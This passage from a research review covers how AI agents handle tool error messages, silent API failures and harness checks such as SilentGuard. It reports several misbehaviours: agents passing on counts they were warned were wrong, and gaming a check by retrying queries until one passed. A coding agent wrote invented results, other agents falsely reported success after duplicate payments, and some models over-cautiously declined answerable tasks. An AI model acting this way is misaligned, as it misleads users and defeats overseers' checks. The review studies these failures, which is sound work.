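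The other result comes from τ-bench, a simulated retail service desk. The notice included the expected and observed values and advice to recover with the available tools, but it didn't name any tools. When the fault was an order status outside the known set, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without the notice and 20 with it. When the fault was a payment that didn't match the item total, it completed 35 of 50 either way. Panthi and Abdelfattah didn't test a vaguer notice on τ-bench, so it is unclear how much the detail contributed to the gain on order-status faults.

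### When a raw error is enough

Studies of database queries seem to contradict the finding that message content matters. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on turning questions into Cypher, a graph database query language. The harness checks each query with the database before accepting it, and a model rewrites any query that is invalid or returns nothing.

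One study compared two kinds of feedback for invalid queries. In the plain version, the model receives only the database's error message. In the elaborate version, software checks which names in the query exist in the database, and an extra model call turns the findings into advice. For example, when a query used YEAR, a function in SQL but not in Cypher, the advice named the Cypher equivalent.

Across 1,917 corrections, the final result matched the reference in 20.9% of cases with the elaborate feedback and 19.9% with the plain error. The small lead also depended on a lenient scoring rule. The correct result was empty in 230 cases, where any query that returned something got full marks on the main measure of overlap. Without those cases, the plain error scored slightly higher on that measure.

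Prokopiou and colleagues ran an equivalence test on 214 queries from two models, because a small difference doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. They scored how well the returned rows matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1. The test ruled out a difference larger than 0.075, but not one of 0.05.

The paper concludes that most of the benefit comes from detecting a failure and sending the query back for another attempt. However, every retry included the error message or the advice, so the experiment can't show whether a request to try again would have worked as well alone.

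The result is easier to reconcile with the text games because the rewriting model received the database's schema in both versions. The schema lists the valid names for node, relationship and property types, so the model already had many of the valid alternatives that the text-game players lacked. The models also knew Cypher well enough to correct some mistakes once they learned that the query was invalid.

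The study also illustrates how a recovery rate can overstate the number of errors fixed. Its harness "recovered" 92% of the queries that had failed at first, but this includes any query that eventually returned data. Only about a fifth of the corrected queries returned exactly the right data, so many of the errors had become silent failures.

*CYGNET* (Tomczak, 2026) describes a related system that can present the same kind of failure to a model in five ways. One gives the raw database error, and another turns a structured report into prose. Both list all the valid names. According to Prokopiou and colleagues, the prose version performed almost as well as the most elaborate one at much lower cost. Since the prose contains the structured report's findings, this supports the result from the text games that format matters little.

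Newer models still benefit from feedback on failed queries. *CypherGuard* (2026) tested a correction system with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing its five components one at a time. Accuracy fell most without the feedback from running the query. That feedback includes both the fact that a query failed and the explanation, so the test can't show how much each one helps.

### When the model needs more than the error

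A raw error is less useful if the correct names are hard to find. ROOT, a software framework for particle physics, has tens of thousands of files and classes, far too many to put in a prompt. In *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 113 ROOT programs that had failed on their first run and repaired each in two ways.

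In one condition, a model revised the program after reading the complete output and error logs. In the other, a second model first read the same logs and chose whether to request a direct revision, retrieve up to three relevant files or classes from a map of the ROOT code, or stop because the fault was in the computing environment. Both conditions started from the same programs and logs and allowed up to five revisions.

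Direct revision repaired 67 programs (59%), and the system with the planner repaired 88 (78%), counting a program as repaired if it ran without signs of failure. The system with the planner repaired 26 programs that direct revision did not, and missed 5 that direct revision repaired. In a separate evaluation that compared 85 of the final programs with reference solutions, the system with the planner also did better, by 56 to 44.

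This is good evidence that a raw error isn't always enough, even for a capable model with five attempts. It doesn't show which addition helped, because the ablation removed the planner and the retrieved code together. The retrieved code probably mattered, since it can show the model which functions exist and how to call them, much like the list of valid commands in the text games. The planner's diagnosis may also have helped by selecting the right code.

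More diagnosis doesn't always lead to better repairs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anomalies to Failures*, represent a failed agent run as a causal error graph, which links the agent's mistakes to one another and to the final failure. They took 100 failed runs by the model GLM-4.6 and had it retry each task once, with either a generic note to retry or one of three hints drawn from the graph: the final failure, all the causal errors, or only the errors whose repair seemed most valuable.

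| Hint | Customer service | Web research | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic note | 28 of 36 | 2 of 29 | 5 of 35 |
| Final failure | 33 of 36 | 3 of 29 | 6 of 35 |
| All causal errors | 29 of 36 | 5 of 29 | 6 of 35 |
| Priority errors only | 30 of 36 | 5 of 29 | 3 of 35 |

The hints did better than the generic note in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was code repair, where the hint with only the priority errors led to two fewer successes than the generic note. Yang and colleagues suggest that this hint left out context needed for a complete fix, or focused the model on too small a part of the problem. With 35 tasks, a difference of two could also be due to chance.

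More detail didn't consistently help. In customer service tasks, where the agent could act in a live simulation and adjust as it went, telling it what had gone wrong overall worked better than listing the mistakes behind the failure. In web research tasks, where it had to answer from the existing evidence without searching again, the list of mistakes worked better.

The graphs came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger than GLM-4.6. The hints therefore contained a stronger model's analysis, whereas a solver can report only what it has computed.

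### From text games to numerical solvers

The largest effects of recovery options come from small models in a simple game, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would use a condition number. Very small models can even respond to an error by repeating it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When they chose among four possible calls, the probability of repeating a failed call rose from 6% to 54% after they had seen it fail. Most of the rise came from the models' tendency to copy the failed call when it appeared in the conversation. The wording of the error had little influence, so we can infer little from such models about what a capable agent could learn from a diagnosis.

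A stronger model can often find the fix itself. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on statistical programs, the diagnostic message didn't name a better distribution. GPT-5.1 usually found one anyway, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rarely did. A list of candidate distributions might have helped the Qwen model a lot and GPT-5.1 very little.

In *Outcome Monitors*, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained at least as much from the recovery options as the smaller V4 Flash. In the test with expired login credentials, agents recovered far more often when the error named a login tool they could use. Even a strong model doesn't know from general knowledge which tools or settings a particular system offers.

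The same distinction applies to a linear solver that returns (0, 2) for the two nearly parallel equations. A capable model may have learned that a stricter stopping rule or a direct method would help, but not whether this tool has a direct method or what its stopping-rule setting is called. A message that names those options could help a strong model too, though less if the tool's documentation is already in the prompt.

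A solver also can't list remedies as reliably as a game lists valid commands, because the right remedy depends on the cause. If someone entered the same equation twice, a message that lists only changes to solver settings could keep the agent from checking its input. Including options to re-read the problem or abstain would reduce that risk.

Advice in a diagnostic message helps more when it fits the fault. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) used software that classified tool errors by their wording and added a sentence telling the agent to retry, change the call or stop. On ToolMaze, agents did 17 to 19 points better when the software was given the exact kind of fault instead of inferring it from the wording. A solver usually has to infer the cause of a fault too.

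No one has tested whether a capable agent doing numerical work needs the diagnosis, the available remedies or both. The ablation suggested for MAVEN-Bench would show or hide the residual and condition number. It could answer this question if it also showed or hid the names of the remedies. If a strong model did as well with the numbers alone as with both, it would be supplying the remedy itself. If it did as well with the remedies alone, the numbers would be adding little beyond a prompt to try something else.

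## Whether agents act on a warning they have read

A diagnostic message can help only if the agent acts on it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi gave agents a wrong number together with a warning that it had failed a check, and most of the agents reported the number anyway. An agent that receives (0, 2) from a solver along with a large condition number is in a similar position.

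### A count that doesn't add up

The study is about silent failures in APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from other software. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many tissue samples come from tumours and passed quality control. If the agent gets the name of the quality filter slightly wrong, the API may ignore the filter and count all the tumour samples. The response carries the usual success code, and the wrong count looks as plausible as the right one.

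Dip and colleagues tried plausible but wrong filter names on 15 public research APIs, and 10 of them silently ignored at least one. In the worst case, ChEMBL, a chemical database, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

Their harness, SilentGuard, checks each count by sending the API extra queries. Suppose 160 records match condition A, and 60 of them also match condition B. Then the other 100 match A but not B. An API that ignores the filter on B returns 160 for "A and B" and 160 for "A and not B". These add up to 320 instead of 160, so the check fails. SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition in the request, because the API could be ignoring any of them.

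Like a residual, the check doesn't require knowing the true answer. But the warnings in this experiment were stronger evidence of an error than many solver diagnostics are. A broken sum normally proves that the API has mishandled a query, while a large condition number shows only that the answer could be far off.

The benchmark, AgentOrchBench, has 36 tasks. In each, the agent has to find how many of the 400 made-up records in a catalogue match two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only counts, so the agent can't check a count by reading the records. In the faulty runs, the catalogue made one of six kinds of error, such as ignoring a filter, treating "and" as "or", or adding 1 to every count. Even adding 1 to every count breaks the sum, since 61 + 101 is 162, not 161. The error recurred on every call, so repeating a query didn't help. Seven models with downloadable weights attempted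 each task twice under each fault and twice with no fault.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

The table shows the averages for the seven models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets. "Unknown" means the agent gave no count, usually because it said the count couldn't be determined.

| What the harness did | Wrong under faults | Correct under faults | Unknown under faults | Correct on clean tasks |
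|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% (32–87%) | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Permission to abstain, no check | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning after a failed check | 70.1% (19–87%) | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% (0–59%) | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholding the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% (0–4%) | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning named the condition that had failed the check, but it reduced wrong answers by only 4 percentage points. The agents evidently noticed it. Their average stated confidence was 1.00 on clean tasks and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning.

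The grader counted any incorrect number as wrong, even if the agent added a caveat. A user who reads "160, but this count failed a consistency check" is better off than one who reads only "160", so the 70.1% somewhat overstates the harm. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, similarly doesn't count a verbal hedge as abstention if the agent goes ahead with the action.

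The prompt that permitted abstention made the largest difference to how agents used the warning. It also said that APIs can return wrong data, and it told the model to verify each response and to say that the count couldn't be determined if it couldn't confirm it. Without the check, the same prompt left 73.3% of answers wrong, so the agents needed both the evidence and an approved alternative to giving a number. Even with both, one model was wrong in 59% of runs.

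SilentGuard depends much less on the model. If a count fails the check twice, the harness removes it from the response and tells the agent not to guess. If the agent still reports a count that hasn't passed the check, the harness rejects the answer up to twice, then answers on the agent's behalf that the count can't be determined. The 1.7% is therefore mainly due to the harness and doesn't show that the agents became better at using evidence.

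A separate comparison shows that enforcement also needs evidence. A language model judged each API response, with or without the counts from the extra queries. Either the agent received the verdict as advice, or the harness used it to decide whether to block the result. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| What the judge saw | Verdict as advice | Verdict enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Task, request and response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
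| The same, plus the extra counts | 71.2% | 6.1% |

With the extra counts, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but when its verdict was only advice, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Without the extra counts, blocking had almost no effect, because wrong counts look just like correct ones.

The same problem explains why *Outcome Monitors*, whose notices had helped agents on ToolMaze, had little effect here. Its learned rules accept both 160 and 60, and they fired in only 3.5% of faulty runs, compared with 6.2% of clean ones. Wrong answers stayed at 72.2% with its notices and at 70.9% when the harness enforced the rules. The agents rarely received a notice, so this result is weak evidence about whether they would have acted on one.

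Showing agents the numbers behind a warning, rather than only a verdict, may make the warning more convincing. An earlier version of the warning displayed the counts from the failed sum but tested only the last condition in the request. The later version left out the counts. Both versions detect a dropped last filter. With that fault, agents were wrong in 71.8% of runs with the earlier version and 82.7% with the later one. When agents were allowed to abstain, the figures were 6.2% and 23.8%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the rest of the wording also differed.

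Agents also found ways around a check when they could still see the failed count. In a variant called Enforce, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed one in view. The error rate under Enforce was 8.8% overall and reached 24.8% for one model. In about half of the wrong answers, the agent had kept trying queries until a different one passed the check, then reported its count. An agent that has to meet a residual threshold could do something similar by changing the equations until the solver reports success.

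### Three GPT-5.6 models

Dip and colleagues later ran some of the same tests on three commercial OpenAI models. Only one responded strongly to the warning.

| | No check | Warning | Warning and permission | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong under faults | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, wrong under faults | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, wrong under faults | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |
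| Average of the three, correct on clean tasks | 92.1% | 71.8% | 78.7% | 98.1% |

Sol acted on the warning without special permission, although it had the highest error rate of the three models without a warning. The warning helped Terra a little and Luna not at all. With only three models, all from one company, it's unclear whether the difference comes from general capability or some detail of their training.

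Average accuracy on clean tasks also fell with the warning, from 92.1% to 71.8%. False alarms from the check probably did not cause the drop, because the check raised none when Dip and colleagues ran it on the clean tasks without a model, and the seven open models lost no accuracy on clean tasks. The runs took place on the internal platform of Genentech, a biotechnology company whose policy bars releasing the logs, so outsiders cannot examine them to find the cause.

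The drop matters because most tool calls in practice are probably fine. For Sol alone, accuracy on clean tasks fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. If one task in ten had a silent fault, the warning would prevent about 8 wrong answers per 100 tasks but lose about 19 correct answers on the clean ones. A warning that makes a model more careful can therefore reduce the number of correct answers overall.

Asking the models to do the checking themselves hurt performance on clean tasks even more. When the prompt included an explanation of the count check and an instruction to run it before answering, the three models gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of faulty runs, but they answered only 20.4% of the clean tasks correctly. They seem to have mostly declined to answer.

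### Fewer wrong answers without more right ones

SilentGuard blocks wrong answers but does not correct them. Among the seven open models, correct answers when faults were present fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, so SilentGuard also discarded most of the answers that would have been right.

That can happen when the fault affects the check but not the answer. Suppose the API ignores the word "not". It correctly returns 60 for "A and B" but also returns 60 for "A and not B". The two counts add up to 120 instead of 160, so SilentGuard withholds a correct count. This fault probably accounts for most of the correct answers in the unguarded runs, because agents were wrong in only 6.2% of the runs with it, compared with 77–93% for each of the other five faults.

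Compared with no check, withholding answers loses 14 correct answers per 100 faulty runs but avoids 72 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. When faults are less common, the drawback is that the agent answers fewer tasks. If a quarter of tasks had faults, SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, whereas an unguarded agent would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong.

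Dip and colleagues tested an automatic repair in which the harness tries to find the right count itself. It recomputes a failed count by other routes and shows a result if it passes the check for the route that produced it. With this repair, the open models were correct in 57.3% of runs on the six original faults and wrong in 3.0%.

The researchers then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness without a language model on 36 tasks per fault. The table shows what the harness would have returned in these 216 cases.

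| | Wrong | Correct | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

Automatic repair returned 49 wrong counts that it had marked as verified. When part of the database timed out, it gave 34 wrong counts out of 36, compared with 20 when the harness did nothing. The "verified" label makes such an error worse because the user cannot tell it from a successful repair. A numerical tool that quietly switches to another solver and reports "converged" carries the same risk.

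All 53 of SilentGuard's wrong counts came from faults that didn't change the sum of matching and non-matching records. For example, if a filter matches only the beginning of a name, a request for "batch_1" also counts the records in "batch_10", so 70 records appear to match instead of 60. The API then returns 90 for the records that don't match, and 70 + 90 is still 160. A check based only on the API's own answers can't detect errors when those answers are all consistent with each other. It also can't detect a condition that the agent left out of its request, just as a solver's residual can't reveal a mistyped equation.

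The counts can also fail to add up when the API is working correctly. If 10 of the 160 records have no entry for B, the API may leave them out of both counts and return 60 and 90. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that such fields need a different test, and that the counts may also not add up if the database changes between queries. They saw no false alarms when they tried the check on 25 live queries, but that is a small sample.

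Agents corrected far more answers when the harness showed them what to change. On nine of the public APIs, agents worked from documentation that gave one wrong filter name. SilentGuard checked each request against the API's published parameter list, rejected unknown names before sending the request, and returned the valid ones. Wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. On the five APIs whose list contained the right name, agents were correct in 80–100% of runs. On the other four, the filter belonged inside a search expression that the documentation didn't mention, and agents were correct in 26–63% of runs.

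In a related test, the filter name was valid but the documentation gave the wrong date format. The harness could detect that the filter had no effect but could not suggest the correct format. Wrong answers fell from 97.1% to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct. Dip and colleagues had predicted at least 50%.

This agrees with the finding from the text games and ToolMaze that agents benefit most from learning what they can do instead. But a list of options isn't always enough. On AgentOrchBench, adding the names of recovery tools to the count warning reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 37.2%, but it also reduced correct answers from 14.1% to 9.8%. The agents mostly took the advice as a reason to abstain, although automatic repair of the same faults showed that the right count could often be recovered.

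### The same gap in other experiments

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to look up the records justifying an action, such as refunding a duplicate charge, before taking it. In 43 cases, they made one decisive record unavailable and counted how often three agents acted anyway. They then varied what else the agents were told.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
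|---|---|---|---|
| Record unavailable | 23 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 23 of 43 |
| With a warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 of 43 | 20 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| With the relevant tool responses supplied | 18 of 43 | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 |
| With a claim that someone had checked the record | 6 of 43 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 43 |

The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often when the record was missing than when it was available. About half still acted without it, and the warning had no clear effect. In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, but this doesn't prove it noticed the record was missing, because it may have asked the tool about something else.

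This is independent evidence that a general warning has little effect, as with the AgentOrchBench prompt that still left 73.3% of counts wrong. It is weaker evidence about solver diagnostics, because the warning was part of the general instructions and didn't point to a particular result.

Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that agents acted much less often when the requester said someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a conflict between a claim and the records than to missing evidence. But a conflict isn't always enough, because SilentGuard's warning also contradicted the count beside it, and most agents reported that count.

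Lin and colleagues also compared agents' judgments with their actions. Given a proposed action and complete evidence, agents correctly approved it in 95–99% of 100 cases. When they had to gather the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they succeeded in only 28–52% of the same cases. Most of this gap seems to come from the extra work of gathering evidence and acting, not from ignoring known facts. In a control test, agents received a proposed action in both settings and only had to decide whether it was permitted. The gap for GLM-5.2 in its own harness fell from 66 points to 13, and in another harness GLM-5.2 did better when it gathered the evidence itself.

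Records of models' reasoning are more direct evidence that an agent can know about an error and still pass it on. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the harness altered the numbers that a code tool returned for arithmetic problems. When two Qwen reasoning models reported the altered number, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Two GPT-5.4 models mentioned a conflict in only 4% and 14% of such runs, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out doubts. Across the search and code tests with all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated corrupted content included a warning to the user.

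The Qwen models found the conflict without a diagnostic, so a warning would have given them little new information. The same study's "Low" reliability labels on search results also did little to stop agents from adopting corrupted content.

An agent can also change course without showing that it noticed the problem. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected tool faults and compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated the result as a problem less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. They didn't recover more tasks than the ordinary models. Kraishan measured noticing by what the agents wrote, so a model that noticed a fault only in its hidden reasoning would count as having missed it. Asking agents in the prompt to check each result didn't improve detection.

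Agents that diagnose a problem correctly may also respond too strongly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and write down each week what they thought was happening. The models identified 84–88% of hidden problems, such as port congestion, usually within a week. Yet two of the four did worse overall than a fixed ordering rule that ignored every symptom. Their records suggest that they often paid more for protection than the problem would have cost them. An agent that responds to every high condition number by running a slow high-precision computation could waste resources in the same way.

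Besides withholding the result, a harness can make an agent take evidence seriously by requiring a review before the agent submits its answer. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested this on 31 mathematics problems, with at most one corrupted tool result in each run.

| Check | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% correct | 81.5% correct |
| Required review of the whole solution | 100% correct | 100% correct |
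| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% correct | 80.0% correct |
| Optional check by a different calculation | 79.3% correct | 84.6% correct |

The agents used the optional checks in only 26 of 109 runs, but their final answer was correct in 25 of those. They may have called for a check mainly when the error was easy to spot, so these results don't show how well the checks would work if agents always used them. The required review was a general request to look for mistakes, with no evidence about which result was wrong. Each model questioned a good result in only one of its 31 clean runs, with no loss of accuracy.

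The required review led to correct answers instead of abstentions, but the conditions were easy because the models could solve most of the problems without a tool and the fault disappeared after one call. In 11 of the 55 reviewed runs, the agent repeated the same call and received the true result. But a solver that stops too early will usually do so again if the agent repeats the call with the same settings.

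## Where in the conversation the diagnostic appears

Each message in a model's conversation has a role, such as user request, model reply or tool result. A solver's warning normally arrives inside the tool result, but the harness could instead repeat it in a new user message, or replace the failed call with a description of it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo and colleagues compared such arrangements while keeping the guidance the same. For some models, the arrangement determined whether they stopped after an unrecoverable error or kept calling the tool.

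### Retry, correct or stop

The study covers three kinds of error. After a transient error, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the same call. After a fixable error, such as a required value left empty, it should correct the call and try again. After an unrecoverable error, such as a refused permission, it should stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues attached no guidance to other errors, such as a missing file, for which the right response depends on the situation.

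Many solver diagnostics, like a missing-file error, can call for different responses. When a solver hits its step limit, the agent may need to raise the limit, try another method, or change nothing if the fit is already good enough.

The first test used six open-weight models and 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools, such as a flight-status lookup. It mainly measured the model's next action, although each conversation then continued for up to five turns. In the ordinary arrangement, the error stayed in the tool result. In the alternative, the harness deleted the failed call and its result, and added a note to the user's request with the call, its arguments and the error. Each arrangement ran with and without a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The table shows how often the six models took the right action.

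| | Transient: repeated the call | Fixable: corrected it | Unrecoverable: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in tool result | 35% | 47% | 84% |
| Error in tool result, with guidance | 62% | 94% | 85% |
| Note in user's request | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Note in user's request, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 83% |

With the error left in the tool result and no guidance, five of the six models retried a call after a transient failure in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. The note raised the rate to 99% even without guidance. But it also made two models call again when they should have stopped. Qwen2.5-7B stopped after 30% of unrecoverable errors instead of 100%, and Qwen3-8B after 60%. The note seems to have made the models more willing to call a tool without improving their judgment of whether they should. The guidance corrected this for both models by giving them the answer, so the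 bottom row measures how well models follow advice, not how well they diagnose errors.

### Keeping or deleting the failed call

Llama-3.1-8B accounts for almost all the failures to stop in the bottom row. It stopped in 1 of 60 cases in the ordinary arrangement and in 0 of 60 after the harness deleted the failed call, even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again." When the harness kept the failed call and a new user message followed it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

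A second study, with 13 models of up to 70 billion parameters, used identically worded notes to separate the two changes. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors in the ordinary arrangement. That rate fell to 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and rose to 100% when the call stayed and the note came in a new user message. For Llama-3.1-8B, a new message had no effect without the failed call, so the effect required both. The arrangement hardly affected the other models. Excluding the two Llama models, results with and without the call differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

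Deleting the failed call may do more harm in long conversations, where it removes context. At 30 moments in real coding sessions, Qwen3.6-27B acted correctly in 58% of cases with the call kept and 46% with it deleted. If responses with unnecessary calls don't count as correct, the difference shrinks to 7 percentage points and could be due to chance. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the difference was 4 points.

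*Feedback That Backfires* found that small models tended to copy a failed call they could see, even when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. A short description of the failure, without the call itself, removed 76% of the increase in repetition. But deleting all trace of the failure was the worst option. When a model with half a billion parameters worked through 24 tasks, exact repeats rose from 31% to 80% of its failed actions, because it always chose its most likely next word and so made the same call when given the same conversation. Neither the description nor the deletion raised the number of tasks it solved.

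Larger models are less prone to copying. When Woo and colleagues applied Gumaan's measure to their own models, the record of a failure made the models less likely to repeat it on average, and more likely in only about 12% of cases. For an agent with a numerical solver, keeping the record is probably better, because an agent that can't see its first attempt has less reason to change the equations or settings.

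### The same claim in four roles

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a message's role more directly. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In the other conditions, they repeated the identical claim in a user message, a tool result or a system message labelled as memory. The table shows how often four of the models explicitly rejected the claim in arithmetic problems.

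| Model | Own reasoning only | Tool result | User message | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 3% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 87% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 90% | 93% | 93% |

Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase, because a second copy inside the model's reasoning had little effect. Llama-3.3-70B overlooked a claim in a tool result almost as easily as one in its own reasoning. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 treated the three outside roles about equally. Woo and colleagues tested only open models, so the disadvantage they found for tool results may not extend to leading commercial models.

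Moving the wrong claim to a different role in the conversation barely changed the final answers. The models had often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one, so the move mainly made them point out the error. The experiment also used a wrong claim, whereas a solver diagnostic is a true statement about a doubtful result. Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent uses a condition number better when it appears in a user message than in a tool result.

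### From the next action to the finished task

Woo and colleagues built their preferred arrangement into an inference engine, the program that runs a model. The engine keeps the failed call and adds the note and guidance in a new user message. It has to detect failures and infer their type from error flags and wording.

On ToolMaze, the benchmark with injected tool faults, the feature raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 points for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for two models of 32 and 70 billion. The smaller models gained mostly on transient faults, where their pass rate rose from 3% to 28%. On permanent faults, an agent passed if it stopped calling tools, even if it didn't complete the task. The feature made no detectable difference on tasks without injected faults.

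The feature also added guidance, so these gains can't be attributed to position alone. The accuracy of the guidance may have mattered more than its position. The client with access to the exact kind of each fault beat the engine by 17 to 19 points, even though it put the guidance in the tool result, the weaker position in the earlier tests. The engine's rules gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 4%, and none for the rest.

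The feature had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, the 24 multi-turn tasks from Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. Poor recognition of errors can't fully explain this, since the client that knew the exact fault did no better. The tasks are long and scored on their final state, which one better decision may not change.

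A small test with a coding agent gave a more encouraging result. A data service refused access, so the agent couldn't get the numbers it needed. With the feature on, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file. With the feature off, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5.

### What a protocol's error flag leaves out

The engine has to guess the kind of error because the usual error flag doesn't identify it. In the Model Context Protocol, that flag is isError, a true-or-false field in a tool's result. The protocol's *Errors* guide for developers using its TypeScript software advises putting any recovery hint in the error text, because the model has nothing else to use. In its example, an agent requests a note that doesn't exist, and the error text lists the valid names.

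Some failures, such as a call to an unknown tool, are returned as protocol errors instead. The Model Context Protocol specification allows clients to show these errors to the model, while the TypeScript guide says they never reach the model. Whether an agent is told that it mistyped a tool's name can therefore depend on the client.

In Mehan's audit, these fields flagged 18 of 21 failures but never gave a specific cause or a repair. Ten of the 18 had isError set to true. The other eight were protocol errors with the same numeric code, which covered both unknown tools and invalid arguments. A program would have treated the three unflagged failures as successes, although their text described an error. No result indicated whether the agent could safely repeat the call. The audit did not cover timeouts or rate limits, where that information matters most.

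A true-or-false error flag suits solver diagnostics even less well. If the tool sets isError to true whenever a solver stops at its step limit, the agent may discard a good result. If the tool sets it to false, software that looks for failures may do nothing. The general rules in Woo and colleagues' engine look for error flags and standard opening words, so the engine would treat a result that lists the numbers and then "converged": false as an ordinary success.

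### Wrong advice and repeated payments

Software that adds guidance also has to get it right, because agents tend to follow it. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, when credentials had expired, advice to run a terminal command cut GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate from 75% to 6%, although the agent had a login tool that would have worked. Even correct advice can do harm if agents can't act on it. When a service rejected a call because of a rate limit, five OpenAI models recovered an average of 6% of the time after the message "Wait before retrying.", because they had no way to wait and mostly ended their turn. They recovered 59% of the time after the bare message "Operation failed." and 88% after a message that named the call to repeat.

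Advice to retry is also risky when the call changes something. Suppose an agent charges a customer and the request times out. The charge may have failed, it may have gone through without the confirmation reaching the agent, or it may still be being processed. In the last case, an agent that checks the list of charges finds nothing and charges the customer again. The first charge then goes through, and the customer is charged twice.

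In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured such duplicates in 25,930 runs with nine models and simulated services for payments, email and other tasks. The instructions normally asked for every action to happen exactly once. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first, but they did so in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way. Checking cannot prevent this unless the agent knows how long a request may be delayed, because a delayed request looks like a failed one until it arrives. Across all nine models, agents reported success in 90% of runs with a duplicate.

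In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, the guidance given to the agent for transient errors is that a retry should succeed. Woo and colleagues tested it on read-only tools and benchmark tools without measuring side effects, and they warn against using it for payments or writes unless something prevents duplicates. A solver that only computes is safe to call again, apart from the extra computation, but retrying a tool that submits a paid simulation job or adds rows to a results database could duplicate the job or the rows.

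The service can make retries much safer by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. The service carries out the request for each key at most once, so a retry can't create a second charge. When Li added key support to every action that could be duplicated, agents used a key in 98% of the runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

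## Case studies of agents doing simulation and design work

An agent that builds a simulation or designs a part often has to produce its own diagnostics. It runs the solver, computes the residual and decides whether the result is good enough to deliver. Case studies show what agents do with this evidence in realistic tasks, but most of the studies change several things at once.

### Fits that miss their own data

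In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) had sixteen language models build simulations of physical devices. For one device, a weight on a spring, the agent received a short description, recordings of the weight's position and speed under different forces, and the noise level of each sensor. It had to assemble the simulation from standard components in the modelling language Modelica, write its own program to fit unknown values such as the mass, and report the errors. The description didn't mention damping, so the agent had to infer it from the recordings.

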